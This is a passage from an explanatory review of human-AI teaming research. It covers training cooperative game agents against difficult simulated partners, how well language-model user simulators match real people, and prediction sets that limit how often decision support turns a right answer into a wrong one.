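The 65% ceiling applies to agents from 2021, and the four agents in the handover study are also older designs. Training has improved since then. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens. Knott and colleagues had suggested varying the kitchens as a next step.

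In games with 73 people, the new agent earned a higher average reward than five earlier agents, including MEP and FCP, even though four of the five had trained in the two kitchens used and the new agent had never seen them. The players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. When agents were paired with AI partners in 100 unfamiliar kitchens, those that had trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely.

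This is a clear improvement in average performance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the agent behaves when its partner freezes, blocks a corridor or relies on it to pick up onions, so we don't know how much it improved in those cases. Running the old unit tests on the new agent would be an easy way to find out.

Researchers have also used automatic search on other systems. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies it to models that control robots from images and instructions. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) adapts the MAP-Elites archive to AI meeting assistants, using natural questions rather than hostile ones. But when the AI's partner talks instead of moving a joystick, the search needs a simulated person who can hold a conversation.

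### Language models as simulated users

Developers now commonly use a language model to simulate the user. They give it a goal, such as changing a flight, and let it talk to the AI system under test.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Each simulator worked through 165 airline and shopping tasks, and three people tried each task, always with the same customer-service agent. GPT-4o behaved quite differently from the people:

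| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to supply all their details at once and to stay calm when the agent made mistakes. This made the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of the tasks with the simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. Many conversations break down because of behaviour the simulators lacked, such as vague requests and impatience.

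Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index of realism from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small experiment, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study. Some habits improved, but the model's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

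Subtracting a few points from an agent's score won't correct for the simulators' friendliness. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were a worse match for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a test that relies on them may overlook the groups that an assistant serves badly.

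The largest gap between models working alone and people using them appeared in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what care they should seek. Some could consult one of three language models from 2024. Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or other sources of their choice.

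The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. They also varied much less, choosing the right level of care in either all ten runs or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem. The problems they did badly on were only weakly related to the ones people did badly on, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

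The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, people left important information out of their first message. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test could easily miss that failure if its simulated patient describes the problem in much the same way every time.

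Bean and colleagues used only one model and one prompt to simulate patients, so a better simulator might match real people more closely. An unrealistic simulator can also affect the assistant itself, not just the test. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that developers also train assistants with simulated users, and examines how the choice of simulator changes an assistant's ability to work with people.

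### Screening with simulations, confirming with people

Kulveit and colleagues propose testing in three tiers. Developers would first test the AI alone, then use simulated people to compare designs quickly, and finally test with real participants when a system is close to deployment. They would use simulated people only for screening because they expect today's simulations to underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety.

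The evidence on variety is now strong, but claims about fatigue are still largely guesses, because the comparisons above used people who role-played short tasks. These participants weren't at the end of a night shift, and those who pretended to have a headache weren't frightened. Even a simulator that matched these participants perfectly might behave differently from real users under strain.

A simulated user doesn't have to be typical to find a real fault, though, as long as a person could plausibly do the same thing. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared ordinary simulated drivers with ones that followed strategies for provoking mistakes. The share of conversations that failed was 19% with the ordinary drivers and 83% with the strategic ones, which also found almost three times as many distinct types of failure per conversation.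 The strategic drivers completed only about half as many conversations in the same time, so the gain per hour was closer to 1.5 times.

Like Joint Activity Testing, unit tests and automatic searches help to show how likely a team is to fail once a situation arises, but not how often it arises. The 83% therefore doesn't estimate how often real drivers would have trouble. Measuring how often situations arise requires observing people. If an agent fails in 60% of the games in which its partner freezes, the overall damage depends on whether partners freeze in one game in 20 or one in 2,000, and ordinary game records could show which.

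Tiered testing tends to favour designs that suit polite, well-organised users if developers send only the best designs in simulation on to human testing. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the simulated tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. This check would reveal a badly misleading simulator, but a small sample of ordinary tasks would still contain few rare failures.

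Researchers could learn more from the same number of participants by starting some of them, with safeguards, in situations where simulated teams failed and letting them act freely. This would measure how often people recover, which the robot demonstrations could not. Other participants should start the task normally, because some failures, like the missing symptoms in the medical study, begin with something no simulated user did.

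## Training an AI teammate for its worst partners

Once developers know which partners an AI teammate fails with, they can try to train it to work better with those partners. This kind of training is part of research on ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation with strangers, which Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) review in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent can't control its teammates, but it shares at least part of its goal with them.

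An agent that trains only with copies of itself (self-play) can do badly with other partners because it picks up habits that work only if its partner shares them. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues tested such an agent in a small Overcooked kitchen. It scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that their program had found. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and this partner went counterclockwise. Either direction is sensible, so a person could easily go counterclockwise too.

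The usual remedy is to train with a varied population of simulated partners, which *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes as a dominant method. One common way to build the population is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains that FCP runs self-play from several random starting points and saves copies of each agent at different stages of training, so the partners vary in skill. The new agent then plays each game with a partner drawn uniformly at random. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 partners in this way.

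### What equal weights leave out

Write U(π, i) for the average score of agent π with partner i. With n partners, the usual training looks for the agent that maximises

[U(π, 1) + U(π, 2) + … + U(π, n)] / n

Training for this average can make the AI much worse with one partner in exchange for small gains with the others. With 20 partners, for example, it favours a change that adds 5 points with each of 19 partners but loses 90 with the last.

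The average also depends on which partners are in the population. *PopGen* (2026) found that self-play agents from different random starting points often end up with the same few habits. In Overcooked, they mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or scooped soup. If 15 of 20 partners behave almost identically, weighting all partners equally gives that one style three quarters of the training.

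### Shifting weight to the hardest partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, keep the population but let the weights change. An opponent inside the training program decides how often each partner appears and tries to make the agent's average score as low as possible. If βᵢ is the weight on partner i, and the weights sum to 1, the goal is

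max over π of min over β of Σ βᵢ U(π, i)

A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, and the opponent can reach that score by putting all the weight on the worst partner. The inner minimum is therefore the agent's score with its worst partner. An agent that solves the problem has the highest possible worst-case score over the training partners. Its average score will be at least that high if it later meets the same partners in any proportions.

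The program finds a solution by gradient descent-ascent, which alternates between adjusting the weights and improving the agent:

1. Give every partner the same weight.
2. Play with the partners and estimate the agent's score with each.
3. Reduce each partner's weight in proportion to the agent's score with that partner, then correct the weights so that none is negative and they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the agent slightly to raise its weighted average score.
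5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the agent scores 10, 6 and 2 with three partners, and the program subtracts 0.05 times the score from each weight. The weights start at one third each and become 13%, 33% and 53% after the correction. The agent now plays with its hardest partner four times as often as with its easiest. As it improves with the hardest partner, the weights move again.

The guarantee comes from adjusting the weights as the agent changes. If the worst weights were found once and then fixed, an agent trained for them could neglect any partner with little weight.

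### Lowest score or largest regret

The opponent can aim for a low score or for high regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result). These two aims can favour different agents, as this invented example shows.

| | Score with partner 1 | Score with partner 2 | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
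| Best achievable | 12 | 6 | | | |

Policy A has the higher average. Policy B has the better worst-case score because it never scores below 6. A has the smaller worst-case regret because it falls at most 4 points short of the best possible score with any partner, whereas B falls 5 points short with partner 1.

The lowest score is the right criterion when results below some level are unacceptable. Villin and colleagues give the example of minimising casualties in surgery. If 2 points means serious harm and 6 means a safe result, B is clearly better, however many points it loses with partner 1.

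Regret is a better criterion when the best possible score varies a lot between partners. If a third partner blocks the serving hatch, every agent's lowest score is zero, so the lowest score no longer distinguishes A from B. An opponent that chooses training partners to minimise the score would choose only this one, and the agent would learn nothing. With regret, the third partner has no effect, because no agent could have scored higher with it.

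The drawback of regret is that calculating it requires knowing the best achievable score. The developer must train another agent specifically for each simulated partner, and if this agent is poor, the regret estimate is too low. Regret is also the same whether the score falls from 12 to 8 or from 6 to 2, though the second loss may matter much more to the person concerned.

### Results with familiar and new partners

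Villin and colleagues tested both versions in a cooking game similar to Overcooked, in which each player sees only part of the kitchen. They trained agents with ten simulated partners and tested them with ten new ones, built by the same method from a different random seed. They compared their method with equal weights, self-play, and fictitious play, in which the agent trains with earlier versions of itself. The scores are averages over two kitchens.

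| Training method | Training partners: average | Training partners: worst | New partners: average | New partners: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise lowest score | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |
| Minimise largest regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |
| Equal weights | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Fictitious play | 130 | 0 | 152 | 17 |
| Self-play | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 |

Both versions improved the worst case without lowering the average. This is surprising, because training with equal weights maximises the average over the training partners, so it should have produced the best one. The equal-weights agent came third, so it had probably not finished learning when training stopped after 40 million steps. In one kitchen, its worst score with the training partners was still close to zero. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights act as a curriculum and speed up learning. Part of the gain might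 therefore disappear if the equal-weights agent trained for longer.

The best agent's worst score also fell from 225 to 66 with the new partners. The guarantee covers only the training partners, although a second theorem extends it to similar ones. If every new partner's behaviour is within a distance ε of some training partner's, the worst-case score falls by less than

ε × T² × r / 2

where T is the number of steps in a game and r is the largest reward in one step. The distance is the total difference in the two partners' action probabilities, in the situation where they differ most. For a game with 400 steps and rewards of up to 20, even ε = 0.01 allows a fall of 16,000 points, far more than any agent scores. The theorem therefore offers no practical assurance for long games.

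A smaller experiment by Villin and colleagues shows the drawback more clearly, because they could calculate everything exactly. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents played three rounds with each of nine partners, such as one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move.

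| Training method | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Maximise lowest score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimise largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Maximising the lowest score raised it from 2 to 3, the most anyone can get with a partner that always defects, but lowered the average by 10%. The opponent had also put so much weight on that partner that the agent never learned how to play with a cooperative one. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored 3 out of a possible 12. Minimising regret avoided this failure and lowered the average by only 4%.

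### Partners with whom nobody could succeed

Changing the weights can't help with a kind of partner that isn't in the population. A program can instead train new partners to expose the agent's weaknesses, but without restrictions it will produce saboteurs, as an unrestricted search for failures would.

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-move game in which the partner has an action that costs the team a point whatever the agent does. A partner trained to minimise the score always chooses that action. They also examined Overcooked agents trained with two earlier methods, which produce variety by rewarding agents for scoring badly with each other. Some stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

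Maximising regret removes the incentive to be a completely impossible partner, but it can still produce bad ones. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, give this example of the team's score:

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner chooses X, the agent always gets the best possible score, so its regret is zero. If the partner chooses Y, an agent that sometimes chooses B has some regret. A partner trained to maximise regret therefore chooses Y, which limits the team to 1 point when 5 were available.

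Researchers have restricted the partners in different ways. Lauffer and colleagues require each partner to be the best possible teammate for at least one agent. This rules out the action that always loses a point, but it allows the cook who walks counterclockwise. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a model to imitate cooperative partners and then freeze it. Their method, GOAT, searches for high-regret partners among those the frozen model can produce. Even with the frozen model, searching for low scores instead of high regret kept leading to unhelpful partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

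### How ROTATE creates difficult but competent partners

ROTATE alternates between creating a partner and training the agent. To create a partner, it holds the agent fixed and trains the partner together with an ideal teammate for that partner. It rewards the partner for both the agent's regret and the ideal teammate's score. A partner does well on both if it is easy to work with for a teammate trained with it, but hard for the current agent.

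In the example with X and Y, suppose ROTATE adds λ times the ideal teammate's score to the regret. X then earns the partner 5λ and Y earns it at most 1 + λ, so X is always the better choice when λ is above a quarter.

A partner's competence needs to be measured throughout a game, not only from the start. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook that works well until someone comes too close, then stops for the rest of the game. Its ideal teammate keeps away, so the robot looks competent when measured from the start. But once an agent gets too close, no teammate can recover. ROTATE therefore measures regret and the ideal teammate's score from all the situations that arise in games with the agent and in games with the ideal teammate.

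Wang and colleagues prove a minimum level of competence for a partner that maximises this objective. Let Λ be the sum of the weights on the ideal teammate's score in the two kinds of game, M the highest such score possible with any partner, and m the lowest score the agent could get with any partner. The ideal teammate's average score, over a mix of the situations that arise, is then at least

(Λ × M + 2 × m) / (Λ + 2)

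With Λ = 6, M = 200 and m = 0, this is 150. In practice, training only approximates the maximum, so the researchers also tested for sabotage directly, using a five-round game that either player could end at once with a loss of one point. Partners trained on regret from the start of the game were almost certain to do this in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

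More competent partners are not always better for training. In one Overcooked kitchen, Counter Circuit, agents did best with new partners when the competence weights were moderate. Very cooperative partners made training easier, but agents learned less from them about unfamiliar habits.

After creating a partner, ROTATE adds it to a collection and trains the agent with all the partners so far, weighting them equally. Wang and colleagues don't give more weight to the partners the agent does worst with, because some partners require incompatible behavior, and focusing on them could stall the agent's learning. Suppose two players must each pick up one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. No agent can succeed every time both with a stranger who always picks the first object and with one who always picks the second.

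The researchers compared ROTATE with six other methods in a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 new simulated partners in each. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. The next table gives each method's score with its worst partner, where 1 is the best known score with that partner.

| Task | ROTATE | FCP | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
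| Foraging | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

ROTATE beat FCP, the standard population method, in all six tasks. Its lead over the best alternative is less certain in Foraging, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but no single alternative came close to it in all six tasks. ROTATE's agents still got less than half the achievable score with their worst partner in four of the five kitchens.

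A method that trains partners only to minimise the agent's score did best in Asymmetric Advantages. Each cook there can make soup alone, so an agent that learns to manage despite a saboteur does well. The same method came last in Foraging and Forced Coordination, where players have to work together. Training against saboteurs seems to teach an agent to do without its partner, which helps only if the task can be done alone.

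### From simulated partners to people

Villin and colleagues tested their agents only with simulated partners. Wang and colleagues added a test with programs that imitate recorded human play. ROTATE scored between 61% and 87% of what two copies of the imitator achieve together, compared with 24% to 66% for FCP. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitators trained on recordings from the same original study didn't cover all the ways people divided the cooking and delivering. An agent could do well with every imitator and still fail with a person whose habits none of them imitate.

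*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested Overcooked agents with 25 people and found that the people followed several different conventions. Self-play had produced only one of these, and it worked well in just half of the situations where the conventions differed.

One way to cover more human behaviour is to give simulated partners human limitations. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained 45 partners for a game in which two players share control of a spacecraft. The partners respond after a delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds and miss small changes in speed or angle. Early evidence suggests that they play more like people than partners without these limits do. But slow reactions can't represent some human differences, such as a refusal to follow the other player's plan.

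The most direct evidence on adversarial training with human partners comes from Chaudhary and colleagues, who had 40 people play with GOAT and five other agents in two Overcooked kitchens. In the more complex kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the best earlier method. In the other, their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were near the maximum. Both methods train with partners from a generative model, but only GOAT searches for difficult ones, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the search.

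Methods other than adversarial search can also improve results with people. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people scored higher with an agent that predicts its partner's intentions than with GOAT or GAMMA. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a study of 40 people in which agents trained with varied, imperfect partners scored highest in all five kitchens.

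These are all average scores, so they don't establish that the worst-served people did better. In the GOAT study, each person played only one game with each agent, and a very low score could come from bad luck or inexperience. Even if none of the 40 people had serious trouble with an agent, up to 7.5% of users still could, by the rule of three. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring the worst case by comparing the number of dishes served by people with particular habits to the number for all players. Its agent was the most consistent of three across six habits, although all three had similar average scores.

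Researchers could also estimate regret for individual people by comparing each person's results with several agents, since they can't train an ideal teammate for a person over millions of games. If someone averages 120 points with one agent and 40 with another over enough games to rule out luck, their regret with the second is at least 80.

It is still unclear how much robust training lowers average performance. In the simulations it usually didn't, but that may be because the alternatives were far from the best possible average. The loss also depends on how common difficult partners are. In the invented example, policy B has the better average only if partner 2 accounts for more than 56% of games. If a fifth of users resembled partner 2, choosing B would raise those users' score from 2 to 6 but lower the average over all users from 10 to 6.8.

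## Limiting how often decision support turns a right answer into a wrong one

When an AI only gives advice, designers can restrict that advice so that it rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one.

*A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (Trautman, 2017) argues that a team should do no worse than either member alone, however unreliable either is. The paper is mainly about shared control, where blending two safe commands can cause a crash, as in the joystick tests. In one thought experiment, a person and a robot steer together through a crowd waiting for a lift. When the bell rings, the person knows which way round the crowd is now best, but the robot cannot interpret the bell. Averaging their commands can lose the person's knowledge. Trautman proposes instead to compute the most probable joint movement of the person, the robot and the crowd, and reports proofs that a team using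 this method does no worse than either member alone in a variety of circumstances.

### Why free choice can't guarantee it

Most decision support leaves the person free to follow or ignore the advice. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this arrangement can't guarantee that the team will do even as well as its less accurate member.

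Peng and colleagues consider yes/no questions on which both team members give a probability. Both members are calibrated, so when one gives a probability of 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a decision. They prove that any rule that meets the standard must, in effect, always follow the same member.

This invented example with 100 patients shows the problem.

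| Patients | Nurse's estimate of an emergency | Score's estimate | Actual emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The nurse and the score are both calibrated, and each alone would judge 70 patients correctly. Suppose the nurse always follows the more confident estimate. For the 20 patients on whom they disagree, that estimate is an 80% chance of an emergency, but none of them is having one. The team judges only 60 patients correctly. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for the same 20 patients and leads to the same errors.

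Someone with past records of both estimates would notice that patients were not emergencies when the estimates differed. Classifying patients as emergencies only when both estimates are 80% would give 80 right answers. But this rule could do badly in another hospital where most patients with differing estimates were emergencies.

The one exception is when a calibrated member is completely certain. That member is then never wrong, so the other can safely defer. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the member may be right less than 95% of the time when the two disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest that one member could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

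The theorem means that a guarantee needs something more, such as data on how the person's and the AI's answers relate. Without a guarantee, a rule may still do well on some wards.

### Short lists instead of single answers

A prediction set is a short list of possible answers that a system gives a person instead of a single answer. A classifier scores every possible answer. The system then lists the highest-scoring answer and any others that score at least 1 − λ, where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

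Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bear, and the classifier gives "dog" 0.50, "bear" 0.30 and "cat" 0.12, with the rest spread over 13 other animals and objects.

| λ | Lowest score allowed | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | dog |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | dog, bear |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | dog, bear, cat |
| 1 | 0 | all 16 answers |

A higher threshold never removes an answer from the set. It makes the set more likely to include the right answer, but it also makes the person's choice harder.

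Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should have to choose from the set of answers a system suggests. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who classified distorted photographs. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also choose something else, which suggests that people weren't good at judging when to overrule the system.

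The classifier was right on about 85% of these photographs and people alone were right on about 77%, so people had little to gain from overruling it. A doctor who has examined the patient may know much more than the classifier, and would lose more by having to choose from its list.

### Counting the right answers that a system takes away

Counterfactual harm is the formal measure of induced errors. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment.

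Suppose two treatments each increase the number of survivors by 30 in every 100 patients. The first saves 30 who would have died and kills no one who would have lived without it. The second saves 40 but kills 10 who would have lived. Doctors would prefer the first because it avoids those 10 deaths, but the survival rate is the same for both.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, apply the same idea to people who must choose from a set. Average counterfactual harm is

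H(λ) = P(right alone and wrong with the set)

Researchers can't observe both results for the same case, so they need an assumption about how people respond to shorter lists. Straitouri and colleagues consider two such assumptions.

- Counterfactual monotonicity is the stronger assumption. If a person would pick the right answer from a longer list, the same person would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it.
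- Interventional monotonicity is about averages. For any given case, people are at least as likely to pick the right answer from a shorter list that contains it as from a longer one.

Working alone is the same as choosing from the full list, so under the stronger assumption, people who are right alone stay right whenever the set contains the right answer. If the set omits it, they must be wrong. Harm therefore occurs exactly when a person is right alone and the set omits the right answer, and researchers can calculate how often this happens from unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

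No experiment can test the stronger assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done with two different lists. Researchers can test the weaker one by giving different lists to different people. Straitouri and colleagues did this with the answers from the 2,751 people and found support for the weaker assumption as long as the photographs were not too easy. They had to pool photographs of similar difficulty because each photograph had too few answers.

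The two assumptions can give very different results. Suppose a person, working alone, gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and the set omits the right answer in 50 cases, including 30 of those 800.

| | Set includes the right answer | Set omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong alone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Under the stronger assumption, harm is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Under the weaker one, it is between 3% and 21%.

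The upper figure comes from the 950 cases where the set includes the right answer. People working alone get 180 of these wrong, and the weaker assumption implies that they get at most 180 wrong with the set, though not necessarily the same ones. In the worst case, the set corrects all 180 original mistakes and causes 180 new ones, which brings the total harm to 30 + 180 = 210.

Such a complete exchange is unlikely, so the true figure is probably much closer to 3%. Collecting several unaided answers per case would narrow the range. For example, if only 30% of people recognise a photograph unaided, decision support can turn a right answer into a wrong one for at most 30% of people, but the formula allows for 70%.

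### Keeping harm under a chosen limit

To choose the threshold, Straitouri and colleagues adapt conformal risk control, a method developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Under the stronger assumption, it works as follows:

1. Collect n cases with known answers, and record what a person answered alone on each.
2. For each threshold, count the cases k on which the person was right and the set omits the right answer.
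3. Calculate (k + 1)/(n + 1), which treats the next case as if it will also be harmed.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which this is no more than the chosen limit α, or any higher one.

Higher thresholds are also safe because longer sets omit fewer right answers.

In the example, a threshold with 30 harmed cases out of 1,000 narrowly fails a 3% limit, since 31/1,001 is 3.1%, but one with 29 would pass. With a 1% limit and fewer than 99 cases, no threshold passes even if none of the cases is harmed, so the system would have to show every answer.

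The method guarantees that average harm is at most α if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. That average is over both new cases and the samples the designer might have collected, so a hospital with an unlucky sample could choose a threshold that causes harm above α.

The weaker assumption gives a much less useful guarantee, because the method then has to limit the upper bound on harm. With a 5% limit in the example, the sets could include the right answer on at most 50 of the 200 cases that the person gets wrong alone, so the system would have to withhold it in most of the cases where the person needs it. In practice, a useful limit therefore depends on the stronger assumption, which nobody can test.

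### What the limit costs in accuracy

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of human answers to the distorted photographs. The first contains the unaided answers of Steyvers and colleagues' 145 participants, which the researchers combined with the five classifiers from that study. These participants never saw prediction sets, so the researchers estimated how accurate they would have been with them, using a statistical model of how people choose. The second contains the answers of the 2,751 people who did use prediction sets, with one classifier.

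The researchers calibrated the thresholds on a tenth of the photographs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different random splits. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. The selected thresholds usually kept harm, calculated under the stronger assumption, below the chosen limit of 1% or 5%.

On the most distorted photographs in the test, the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit. On the two easier levels, where people alone were right 86% and 90% of the time, a low limit barely reduced accuracy. Small calibration samples also made the method stricter than necessary. With more data, it accepted settings closer to the 1% limit, where accuracy was highest.

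A harm limit therefore directly restricts induced errors as well as raising the average. But requiring people to choose from the set makes the remaining bad cases worse, because nobody can be right when the set omits the right answer. The physicians who used CORA, the AI system for skin conditions, kept 31 of their 48 right answers when it was wrong. If they had been required to choose from a set that omitted the right answer, they would have kept none. This requirement is worthwhile only if the set omits the right answer rarely enough to make up for that loss.

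The method also counts every error equally, so mistaking a bear for a dog matters as much as missing an emergency. Straitouri and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their consequences. They also mention a study in which a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. That result doesn't show how many right diagnoses the tool turned into wrong ones.

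### Lists that the person and the AI build together

A person who proposes answers first can give the system information that the classifier lacks. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, let a person propose a list, which the AI then edits. They set two requirements:

- If the person's list contains the right answer, the AI removes it with probability at most ε.
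- If the person's list omits the right answer, the AI adds it with probability at least 1 − δ.

They prove that the shortest lists that meet both requirements use two thresholds, one for answers that the person proposed and one for all others. For example, the list might keep a diagnosis that the doctor proposed if the AI's estimated probability for it is at least 2%, but add a new one only if that probability is at least 30%.

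To set the thresholds, the designer sorts past cases by whether the person's list contained the right answer, then calibrates one threshold on each group. If new cases resemble the old ones, both guarantees hold however good or bad the AI and the person are, though a poor AI produces longer lists.

The guarantee also limits lost answers as a share of the cases the person had right, rather than of all cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, 30 lost answers are 3% of all cases but 3.75% of the 800 that the person had right. If the person were right on only 100 cases, a limit of 3% of all cases would let them lose 30% of their right answers, which a 3% limit on ε would not allow.

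The table gives the share of lists that contained the right answer and the average length of the lists.

| Task | Person's list | AI's list | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily distorted photographs | 80%, 2.00 answers | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 90%, 9.12 | 93%, 3.14 |

Joint lists contained the right answer more often than people's lists and were shorter than the AI's. However, the researchers constructed the people's lists in both tasks. For the photographs, they took the two most common answers from several people, and for the diagnoses, they took the top entries from lists in a synthetic dataset. Nobody used the joint lists to make a decision, so the results don't show how often people would have picked the right answer from them.

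### Limits on harm in a conversation

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to conversations in which the person and the AI revise their lists several times. The user decides what counts as harm. For example, the AI might have to keep the right answer whenever the person's latest list contains it, or only after the person has proposed it twice in a row. A conversation counts as harmful if the AI breaks the rule in any round.

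They tested this with 50 people, who estimated the number of shapes in each of 20 cluttered pictures. A person saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. The AI then showed its own list. The person looked again for half a second and revised the guess, and the AI updated its list before the person's final answer. They randomly assigned people to versions of the AI with different limits.

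In the version with a 5% limit on harm, people abandoned a right guess 35.3% of the time when the AI's list omitted the right number, and 5.1% of the time otherwise. Some of this gap may be because the pictures that misled the AI were also harder for people. People abandoned right guesses more often when the limit on harm was 30% than when it was 5%, and this comparison is stronger evidence because the versions were randomly assigned.

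The guarantee covers the AI's list, but not what the person does with it. Suppose the list omits the right number on 5% of the trials that start with a right guess. At the measured rates, people would abandon about 6.6% of their right guesses, almost three quarters of them when the list did contain the right number.

These losses also give reason to doubt the stronger monotonicity assumption, that nobody gives up a right answer that is still on the list. They don't disprove it, because people in this study could give answers that weren't on the list and might have changed their minds after seeing the picture again.

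### Combining answers and delegating cases

A system can combine the person's answer with the model's, or send each case to one of them, instead of giving the person a list. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask whether the team's answers stay calibrated if the person and the model are each calibrated.

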